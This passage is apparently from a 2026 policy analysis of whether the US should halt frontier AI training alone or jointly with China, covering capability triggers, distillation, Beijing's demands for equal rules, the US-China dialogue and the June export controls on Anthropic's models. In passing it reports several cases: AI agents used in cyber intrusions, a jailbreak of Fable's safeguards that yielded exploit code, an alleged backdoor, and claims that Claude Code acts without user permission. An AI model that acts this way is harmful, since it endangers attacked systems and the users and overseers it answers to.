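But organizations that use Mythos to repair their software could keep using it during a training halt. They would lack only its successor, which they would need most once a rival had a model that could find flaws Mythos had overlooked. Because several American companies are close in capability, a competitor might supply a better model within a few months. If the same trigger then stopped the competitor too, the United States would have to defend itself with its existing models and would need to know that China had stopped at the same level.

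Better models also help attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg treat the campaign as proof of Chinese bad faith, which it may be, but the attackers used an American model. A stronger successor would have improved American defenses only if its developer could also keep it from the attackers.

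### Cheating and copying

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an AI agreement and break it. They argue that American courts and public institutions would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore them. They also think inspectors would have little to look for, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any visible change.

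A halt that binds only an American developer requires nothing of China, so China could not cheat on it. The objection that China might cheat matters for a common trigger rule, a reciprocal halt or a worldwide halt. Supporters of a halt therefore face an awkward choice between a version China could cheat on and one in which China promises nothing.

The paper's best historical example does not quite fit the objection. Dodge and Hochberg write that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its arms after the First World War, but lacked the political will to stop it, so better inspection would not have solved the problem. The example of the legal brief and the fraudulent email concerns how people use a finished model, but a training halt would require inspectors to find large training runs. Those runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity.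 Dodge and Hochberg list both among the points where governments can apply control.

Their evidence on chip smuggling is harder to answer. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters examined more than 50 public tenders and found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States cannot trace the chips it sells, inspectors could not be sure they had found every data center. The same problem affects their own plan to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise, because enforcing a ban on sales also requires detecting evasion.

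China could also gain by copying American models. On the day of Bessent's refusal, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of data that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought Beijing might have known, The Straits Times reports. Bessent told the House committee that distillation, as this practice is called, was "a polite scientific word for steal". It relies on the answers models give to customers and was already happening without a halt. Stealing a model itself would be worse, especially for a halted company, which could not make the stolen copy obsolete by training a better one.

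This objection applies to one halted company as much as to many. A company can reduce the danger by withholding its most capable model, since competitors cannot distill a model they cannot query, and by moving engineers from training to security. But it cannot control copies that others have already made. Bessent warned in the Axios interview that Chinese models with 80% or 90% of American ability could become available anywhere without safeguards. If so, an American halt alone would only briefly delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and Washington would have more reason to want Chinese developers under the same trigger.

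### Bargaining power and restarting

Bessent believes China discusses AI with the United States only because the United States is ahead. He argued this in New York in June, a month after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, and repeated in October that losing the lead would mean losing leverage. Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants agreements because it is behind, but they conclude that Washington should refuse them. In their view, Beijing hopes to slow the United States while China catches up.

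The Center for American Progress explains China's interest differently. It thinks Beijing probably worries most about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control, because the resulting chaos could threaten Communist Party rule. The evidence is thin, mainly a speech in which Xi said AI must always remain under human control. But if the explanation is right, China wants a halt on an American company, and Washington could ask for something in return. Halting the company first would give up that leverage. A short halt with a fixed end date would give up less, since Washington could still offer to extend it if China joined.

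A halt on one company would also leave most of the American lead intact, and with it most of the leverage Bessent describes. It might even add leverage, because Chinese state television has demanded that the United States prove any rules bind its own companies, and a company that had stopped would be good proof. Either way, leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to trade some of the lead for something else. Dodge and Hochberg are unwilling to do that, and Bessent has not said what he would trade it for.

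The last objection is that a halted program may be hard to restart. In a related argument, Dodge and Hochberg say past treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons it had agreed to limit, while a rival that cheated went on learning. For AI, the loss would be greatest at the halted company, whose researchers could leave for domestic competitors. In a national halt, those competitors would stop too, so more researchers might take their knowledge abroad.

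According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. This shows that a company can restart after a few weeks when it chooses the date itself, but it is weak evidence about a six-month halt that ends only when an international body agrees. OpenAI continued its smaller runs during its pause. Allowing small experiments and safety research during the longer halt would help a company keep its staff, but would also make the halt harder to police.

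Dodge and Hochberg present denying China chips and expertise as the alternative to limiting AI. They cite estimates that the West will control these inputs for another five to ten years, and they think strict enforcement could make it ten. If they are right, the United States could keep a substantial lead for years, and halting one company for a few months would be relatively safe. Their policy conflicts much more with a worldwide halt, which would need the consent of China, whose government wants those restrictions lifted.

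### Asking China first

In a September report, the Center for American Progress urged American officials to ask China directly whether it would help develop ways to pace AI. The Center does not propose that the United States halt first. It argues that talks with China do not require trust, as long as both governments understand how severe the risks are of losing control of frontier AI.

They wanted the September talks to produce a channel for urgent safety warnings, a working group on pacing, and a joint statement by the two presidents. They also wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" that would require both to slow down. This would be a first step toward a common trigger, though the report defers the questions of how severe the danger must be and how long any slowdown would last. The talks led to a dialogue and plans for an incident channel, but in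 October Bessent was still describing the warning system as something the United States would propose (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

The report does accept one kind of one-sided action, which is publishing research on keeping AI under human control. It recommends that both countries do this, and suggests that the United States might benefit even if China did not publish, because Chinese developers could use the American results to make their own models safer. Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson from Atoms for Peace, the program under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. Some of that technology and training ended up in weapons programs. The comparison applies better to sharing methods for building stronger models than to sharing safety and control research, which is all the Center for American Progress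 proposes. But the two are not always easy to separate, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful for an attack.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues that Washington can influence Beijing by being honest about what it observes and how it is responding. The Center for American Progress therefore suggests giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, without specifying how. The employees and the Center for American Progress are both asking for coordination, so neither can be counted as supporting a halt at an American company while China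 continues.

### How firm the refusals are

Bessent said he refused to pause because China would not pause. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his mind. His other statements suggest that he wants the United States to stay ahead. If so, he could accept a worldwide halt, which keeps the American lead at seven months in the worked example. A common trigger rule would be harder for him to accept, because American developers would wait while China caught up, even if Beijing fully complied.

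He also had reasons to sound firmer in public than he might be in private. He spoke on 8 September, as the two governments prepared for talks on AI safety, and an offer to pause would have weakened his position before the talks began. The Straits Times' report suggests that he aimed his warning about China at Americans who object to data centers near their homes. The warning may therefore be better evidence of how the administration defends construction projects than of what it would do with a dangerous model.

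Trump's statements have varied with the occasion. He dismissed the danger in September, welcomed guardrails after losing Congress, and rejected international regulation 11 days later in front of foreign leaders. He insisted throughout on staying ahead of China, so that is the most reliable part of his position. His opposition to regulation is a weaker guide to what he would do, since by September his administration had quietly created what amounted to a licensing system for American frontier models, according to the Center for American Progress.

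## Chinese demands for equal rules and the US–China dialogue

Bessent ruled out an American pause, arguing that China would not pause. Chinese officials have not publicly said whether they would. They have mostly responded instead to the American claim that China's progress in AI is itself a danger.

### The reply to Amodei

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his call for pacing, a reporter raised the subject at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular press briefing. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive AI development but did not say whether AI was advancing too fast or whether China would slow down.

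Guo's silence on pace does not amount to a refusal. *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (朱 and 王, 2026), a report by the state broadcaster, describes the question as one about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat to the United States. If that is accurate, nobody had asked him about pace. Xinhua's English translation of his answer also uses "fear-mongering" where he spoke in Chinese of spreading "threat narratives". An English reader could take him to be dismissing warnings about AI, but in Chinese he seems to be objecting to the portrayal of China as the threat.

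Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) summarizes the editorial's charge that Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese development first, to widen the gap, and then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. The editorial cited three measures as evidence: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machinery, a campaign against distillation, and better protection against theft of model weights, the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves.

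This account of Amodei's plan is hostile but recognizable, since the plan did combine a wider American lead with an eventual agreement. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, highlighted another part of the plan, that any near-term slowdown should preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. From Beijing's perspective, China would enter the talks further behind and then have to remain behind.

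Later events probably made the charge more convincing in China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had also asked Washington to crack down on remote access to data centers outside China. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Washington had adopted one of the restrictions on China that he had sought, while Trump still opposed slowing American developers.

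Still, the editorial acknowledged that AI carries risks, warning that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. That is an argument for including China in any rules, but it does not specify what the rules should limit.

### Two conditions for talks

Beijing's clearest terms came from the social media account Yuyuan Tantian, two weeks before Guo's answer. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account is affiliated with the state broadcaster, CCTV, and often signals official thinking. On 30 August, as the two governments prepared for talks on AI, it published *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has contracted the American disease") (玉渊谭天, 2026). Most of the post accuses Anthropic's programming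 tool, Claude Code, of monitoring users and acting without their permission, but it also sets two conditions for the talks.

The first was to distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition", with all participants drawing the line together. The second was that the United States must prove that any rules bind its own companies equally. Before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks, Washington should investigate American companies and subject them to outside audits, according to the translation that the Center for American Progress quotes.

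The Center cautions against reading too much into the post, which is not a government position. But Xi had expressed similar ideas in July, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Jewish World Review quotes him as opposing "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". He also called for a fair system of global AI governance in the speech's title, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026) records.

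The first condition would favor basing a capability trigger on tests of particular dangerous abilities. Almost any commercially useful improvement can raise a general score like the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Beijing could call a halt at a score of 167 a limit on competition. Beijing would find it harder to say that about a test of whether a model can break into well-defended systems without help. The Center for American Progress also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is close to a capability trigger, although "possible regulation" may mean much less than a halt.

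Washington could not meet the demand to draw the line jointly by simply adopting OpenAI's Critical level as the trigger. Yuyuan Tantian complained that the United States wanted China to accept "an order partly defined by American companies". Even agreeing on vocabulary could take time, because Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted.

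The Center thinks the United States already mostly meets the second condition. Several state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Washington had also restricted the release of American models but not Chinese open-weight models. This reading is generous, because investigations are not rules and the audits are more than a year away. Yuyuan Tantian had complained that the final version of a US executive order cut the government's access to models before release from 90 days to 30 and kept participation voluntary. Someone who objects to voluntary rules is unlikely to be satisfied by a pause that OpenAI chose for itself and could end at any time.

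Some restrictions on American companies also look unequal to Chinese observers. The Center counts the June export controls on two Anthropic models as a limit on an American developer, but *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper *China Daily*, presents them as a Cold War tactic for keeping frontier technology from foreigners. A training halt would be harder to portray that way, because American customers would have to wait for the next model too.

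The talks went ahead in September, although the administration's review system for American models was still secret and the Illinois audits had not begun. Beijing either thought Washington had done enough or had meant its conditions as an opening position.

### Equal rules applied to a halt

Yuyuan Tantian was writing about releases, disclosure and audits, so applying its second condition to training goes beyond what it wrote. If Washington ordered OpenAI to stop training under a published rule and let outsiders confirm that it had, this would be strong evidence that American rules bind American companies. Beijing would have no reason to complain that Chinese developers were still training.

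The same condition would count against halting a Chinese company while American ones continued. In the worked example, the leading Chinese developer reaches OpenAI's score of 167 in month 7. If the rule had stopped only OpenAI, Anthropic would have reached about 173 by then. Stopping the Chinese developer would require Beijing to enforce a limit that an American company had passed more than five months earlier. A developer-only halt could therefore meet the condition for an American company but not for a Chinese one.

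A common trigger rule does better, provided the American halts are still in force in month 7. OpenAI and Anthropic would both be halted at 167 when the Chinese developer reached that level, so Beijing would be enforcing a rule that had already stopped two American companies.

Fixed six-month halts would be more awkward. OpenAI would stop at once and resume in month 6. Anthropic would stop after 1.7 months and resume in month 7.7. The Chinese developer would have to stop from month 7 to month 13, and for most of that time both American companies would be training beyond the trigger. The American lead would shrink to one month and then grow back to seven. Each company would have halted for the same length of time under the same rule, but in month 9 observers in Beijing would see a Chinese company halted while its American competitors pulled ahead.

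Beijing could avoid this by insisting that nobody resume until every halt had ended. All three companies would then restart from the same level in month 13, and Washington would have lost its lead. A worldwide halt would treat every company alike, but it would keep China seven months behind for as long as it lasted. It is therefore the halt Bessent could most easily accept and the least attractive one to a Chinese government that wants to catch up.

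### What Beijing would gain and lose

War on the Rocks (2026) quotes China's current five-year plan as calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference at which Xi spoke. A halt on Moonshot would work directly against the plan's ambition, while a halt on an American leader would serve it without requiring any sacrifice from China.

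American export controls complicate any exchange of halts. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. The controls would keep slowing Chinese developers during an American halt and would remain after a Chinese one. Beijing could reasonably ask for chips in return for halting a company's training. Washington has allowed some chip sales, but Fudan CGAIG, a research center on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees this as a compromise to keep the Chinese market, not a softening of policy.

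In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks, and pursuing a modest exchange of technical practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks. That separation is workable for a discussion of testing methods, but it would be much harder to maintain for a halt, because a halt changes the competitive balance as chip controls do.

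China also has an interest in open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once released. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* estimates that roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones. Halting a Chinese developer would interrupt the supply of newer models to everyone who relies on them. It would also do little about a dangerous model whose weights were already public, since others could continue training it. Tests of open-weight models would therefore have to find the danger before release.

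Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. Based on its handling of COVID-19, she expects Beijing would close itself off rather than share what had happened. China might then secretly stop one of its own companies. This would reduce the danger, but Washington could not see the halt and so would have no reason to begin or continue one of its own.

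Senior Chinese officials do take some AI risks seriously. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. These are not necessarily the risks that worry American researchers. War on the Rocks notes that China considers AI a matter of regime and party security as well as international security. An AI that helped people organize against the party could count as a security risk even if it remained under human control.

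Chinese officials also have two reasons to fear American models. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing worries about a model its developer cannot control. Bloomberg's sources describe anxiety that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon against China, and resentment that Anthropic denies China access to it for ordinary purposes. If Anthropic alone stopped training, Mythos would still exist, and another American company might soon build something stronger. Beijing would benefit more from a halt that covered every American developer above the trigger, which may be why it talks about rules for American companies in general.

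### Disagreements among Chinese scholars

Chinese experts differ over how much of the problem is American. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance argues that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thinks AI companies benefit from making their technology look dangerous, because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure and investors value them more highly. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, thinks Amodei's plan is contradictory because it depends on China's cooperation but is also meant to hold China back.

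Xiao and Liu explain why an executive might exaggerate, but that is not evidence that Amodei did. Xiang's objection is stronger because it would hold even if Amodei were sincere. A government is less likely to stop its own company at the request of a country that is also trying to slow that company by other means.

Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at the same university as Xiao's institute, finds contradictions on both sides. Its examples include a report by China's national vulnerability database that Claude contained a backdoor (a hidden way into a system), after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Yuyuan Tantian treats the alleged backdoor as proof of American misconduct, while the Tsinghua center sees the report as part of a pattern of retaliation that could undermine the talks.

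Wang and Zhang object to restricting access to frontier models, while Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University, wants governments to agree soon on red lines for military AI because he considers language models too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons (Yang, 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*). A person could hold both positions, since the first concerns who may use a model and the second concerns what armies may use it for.

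Some Chinese experts who warn about catastrophic risks have good access to the government. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, includes former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as mainly a way to represent China abroad. In June 2025 the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Unless that has changed, Beijing would need another body to run the tests that could lead to a halt in a Chinese company's training, or to check test results from abroad.

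All of these people work in a country where the Communist Party controls the press. Their published views probably vary less than their private advice, and criticizing American companies in print is safer than proposing that a Chinese company halt training.

### The dialogue in 2026

The two governments had tried talking before, in 2024, when an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the risk of runaway AI. The Chinese side dismissed the concern as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, concluded that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". China could test whether a proposal is a trap by demanding that the limit apply to American companies first.

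Trump and Xi revived the subject at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). This suited both governments because neither had to stop anything its own developers were doing. Before the September talks, Washington floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" against AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. Yuyuan Tantian had demanded proof that binding rules applied to American companies, which self-policing would not have provided.

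Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September and proposed a dialogue that would include notification of AI incidents. Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 September, and each government published its own account. The US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China, as quoted in War on the Rocks, said more generally that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control".

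The accounts also use different terms for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The passages quoted from the Chinese account use "AI". The difference would matter little in a statement of good intentions, but a rule that halts a company would need one definition of the technology it covers.

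War on the Rocks classes the September measures as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They include no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow AI development in either country. They are modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline led to permanent centers for reducing nuclear risk, but only in 1987. AI triggers would have to come much faster to affect the models that worry people now.

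The United States and China used warmer language in November despite a new dispute over chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department's rule on remote access to chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said that month that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But on the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI. Xi urged the same audience to keep technology development open, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

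George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that both sides might prefer to start with subjects easier than AI and chips, such as farm trade, and build trust from there. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear whether the AI exchange due by November took place.

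By then the two governments had agreed to talk, open an incident channel, share best practices against misuse, and keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these commitments limits training in either country. A capability trigger would require Washington and Beijing to agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop, and as of late September they had not publicly specified which incidents would be serious enough to report.

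## Restrictions governments have already placed on their own developers

Although they are rivals, the US and Chinese governments have both held back models made by their own companies. The US government did so twice in June 2026, despite its public warnings about falling behind China.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both versions, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Customers kept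 access to its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for certain exports. Such letters usually concern particular foreign buyers, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

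Neither ground fits the order well. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export control bureau had advised that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked it. The military intelligence rule applies to a limited set of countries, as Harvard Law Review points out, but the order covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

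Very few officials had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it. Such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). But this letter controlled who could use a finished model, so an administration that wanted to enforce a training halt might not be able to avoid those approvals the same way. The letter came closest to affecting development when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both versions. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, companies could need licenses for foreign staff who build AI systems. Requiring those licenses could considerably slow a developer with many foreign researchers, but its other staff could continue training models.

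The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the government restricted an American model for a capability that a freely available Chinese model also has.

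Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Kessler said Commerce had relied on the government's own risk assessment, and the administration claimed that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. There was no agreed scale for judging how serious such a bypass was, so neither side could settle the argument by pointing to a threshold.

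The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing and research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's final letter cited the company's pledge to address the models' security risks.

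Washington's treatment of Anthropic may be a poor guide to how it would treat a company it regarded as its national champion. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI accepted a milder restriction in the same month. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and two smaller models to a small group of partners. The White House had asked it to limit the release because of the models' advanced capabilities, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Officials approved access one customer at a time (The Next Web, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The restricted preview had lasted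 about two weeks by 9 July, when Quartz (2026) covered the government's approval of a public launch.

OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to the preview but objected to making such a process the long-term default. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

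OpenAI had already concluded that Sol did not reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Washington's request for a delayed release thus came at a lower level of danger than the one at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Washington might still reject an equally low trigger for a training halt, because a halt would hurt the company and the country much more than a delayed release.

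### The June executive order

Kessler was referring to a voluntary review that Trump had created by executive order on 2 June. In late May, Trump had canceled the signing of an earlier draft hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). The version he signed about two weeks later shortened the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical. Concern about China delayed the order and may have weakened it, but did not stop it.

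The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The threshold is close to an official capability trigger, but crossing it leads only to a voluntary review, and the order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models. The tests would also be hard to use in an international rule because they are classified, so Beijing could not check whether an American model had crossed the threshold.

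### The exemption for open-weight models

The administration completed the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told leading American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible system, arguing that formal regulation would strangle innovation and become obsolete within 48 hours.

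According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, so it exempts open-weight models from American companies as well as Chinese ones. The review still falls mainly on American companies, because the leading ones mostly sell closed models, while their Chinese rivals have released many open ones.

The US government would have little influence over Chinese companies even without the exemption. American developers cooperate partly to keep the government's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exemption may also be temporary. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. They were separately discussing limits on the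 use of Chinese models.

### How much of the lead Washington risked

In June, the US government held back leading American models while Chinese developers remained free to release theirs. This is evidence against the simplest reading of Bessent's and Trump's statements, that the government would never restrain a leading American company unless China restrained its own. But neither restriction stopped training, so Anthropic and OpenAI could keep working on their next models. Even if all US frontier training had stopped for the 18 days of export controls, the country would have lost only about a twelfth of the seven-month lead in the worked example.

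The export controls also served competition with China. The Commerce Department partly justified them by the risk that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models. A government that cared only about staying ahead could impose such controls and still refuse a training halt, because keeping a model from foreign rivals protects its lead, while delaying the next model gives up some of it. Washington could also end the controls whenever it chose, but it could not end a training halt on its own if an international body had to approve the restart.

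The controls still caused problems. Allied countries lost tools they had used for cyber defense, according to Axios. Within a week, House members wrote to Commerce with questions about American competitiveness (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. The same objection would apply to a halt on a named company, but less so to a halt set off by a published trigger common to all companies, even if only one had reached it.

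### Official reactions to the voluntary pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in August and September. No federal agency appears to have publicly supported the pauses or objected to them, for example by arguing that they gave away part of the American lead. Bessent came closest to supporting them in October, when he advised AI executives to slow down themselves, but his example was a delayed release. The state investigations of OpenAI concerned the attack on Hugging Face, not the company's pause. In September, the Center for American Progress said it was unclear whether the federal government was also investigating OpenAI.

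The lack of public objections to such short, partial pauses is only weak evidence that the US government would tolerate a halt that binds only its own leading developers. Officials may have received private assurances that the delays would be brief. They would have had much more reason to intervene in a pause long enough for a Chinese developer to catch up.

### China's rules for its own companies

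China has regulated its AI developers for longer than the United States has, and its rules are binding. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts more than half a dozen national regulations. The first, in 2021, covered recommendation algorithms. Later ones dealt with deepfakes, the labeling of AI-generated content and psychological harm to users.

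The most important restriction, from 2023, applies to generative AI models that the public can use. Companies must register these models with the government and test them before release. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Companies must also screen their training data.

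These rules slowed releases at first. Some companies waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. When the regulation took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. By early 2025, DeepSeek was close enough to its American competitors that US technology stocks lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Sheehan uses this history to answer Trump's argument for canceling the May signing. He argues that if China could narrow the gap under much heavier rules, the United States need not lose its lead under modest ones.

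Sheehan does not think regulation caused China's progress. He gives more weight to researchers, capital and computing power, though he thinks it helped that Chinese regulators issued narrow rules and revised them quickly. American companies have since regained some of their advantage, which he attributes to their greater capital and computing power. Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without the rules, so the history shows only that the rules did not stop them from narrowing the gap.

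The content rules are also weak evidence about a training halt. They mainly govern what a finished model tells the public, which a company can often change with filters or a little further training. The company can train its next model while it waits for approval. Data screening does affect training, but it restricts what developers may use without ordering them to stop. The tests also cover a different kind of danger. A model could give the politically correct answer to every question and still be able to break into well-defended computer systems.

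The rules are better evidence of Beijing's priorities. It accepted delays at its own companies, without asking Washington for anything similar, because it wanted to control what AI models told the public. It might also accept a halt if it came to see an uncontrollable model as a threat to Communist Party rule. Chinese regulators have met AI companies frequently since 2022 and now understand the technology much better. That experience would help Beijing enforce a halt at home, though it would not let Washington check that the company had stopped.

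### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

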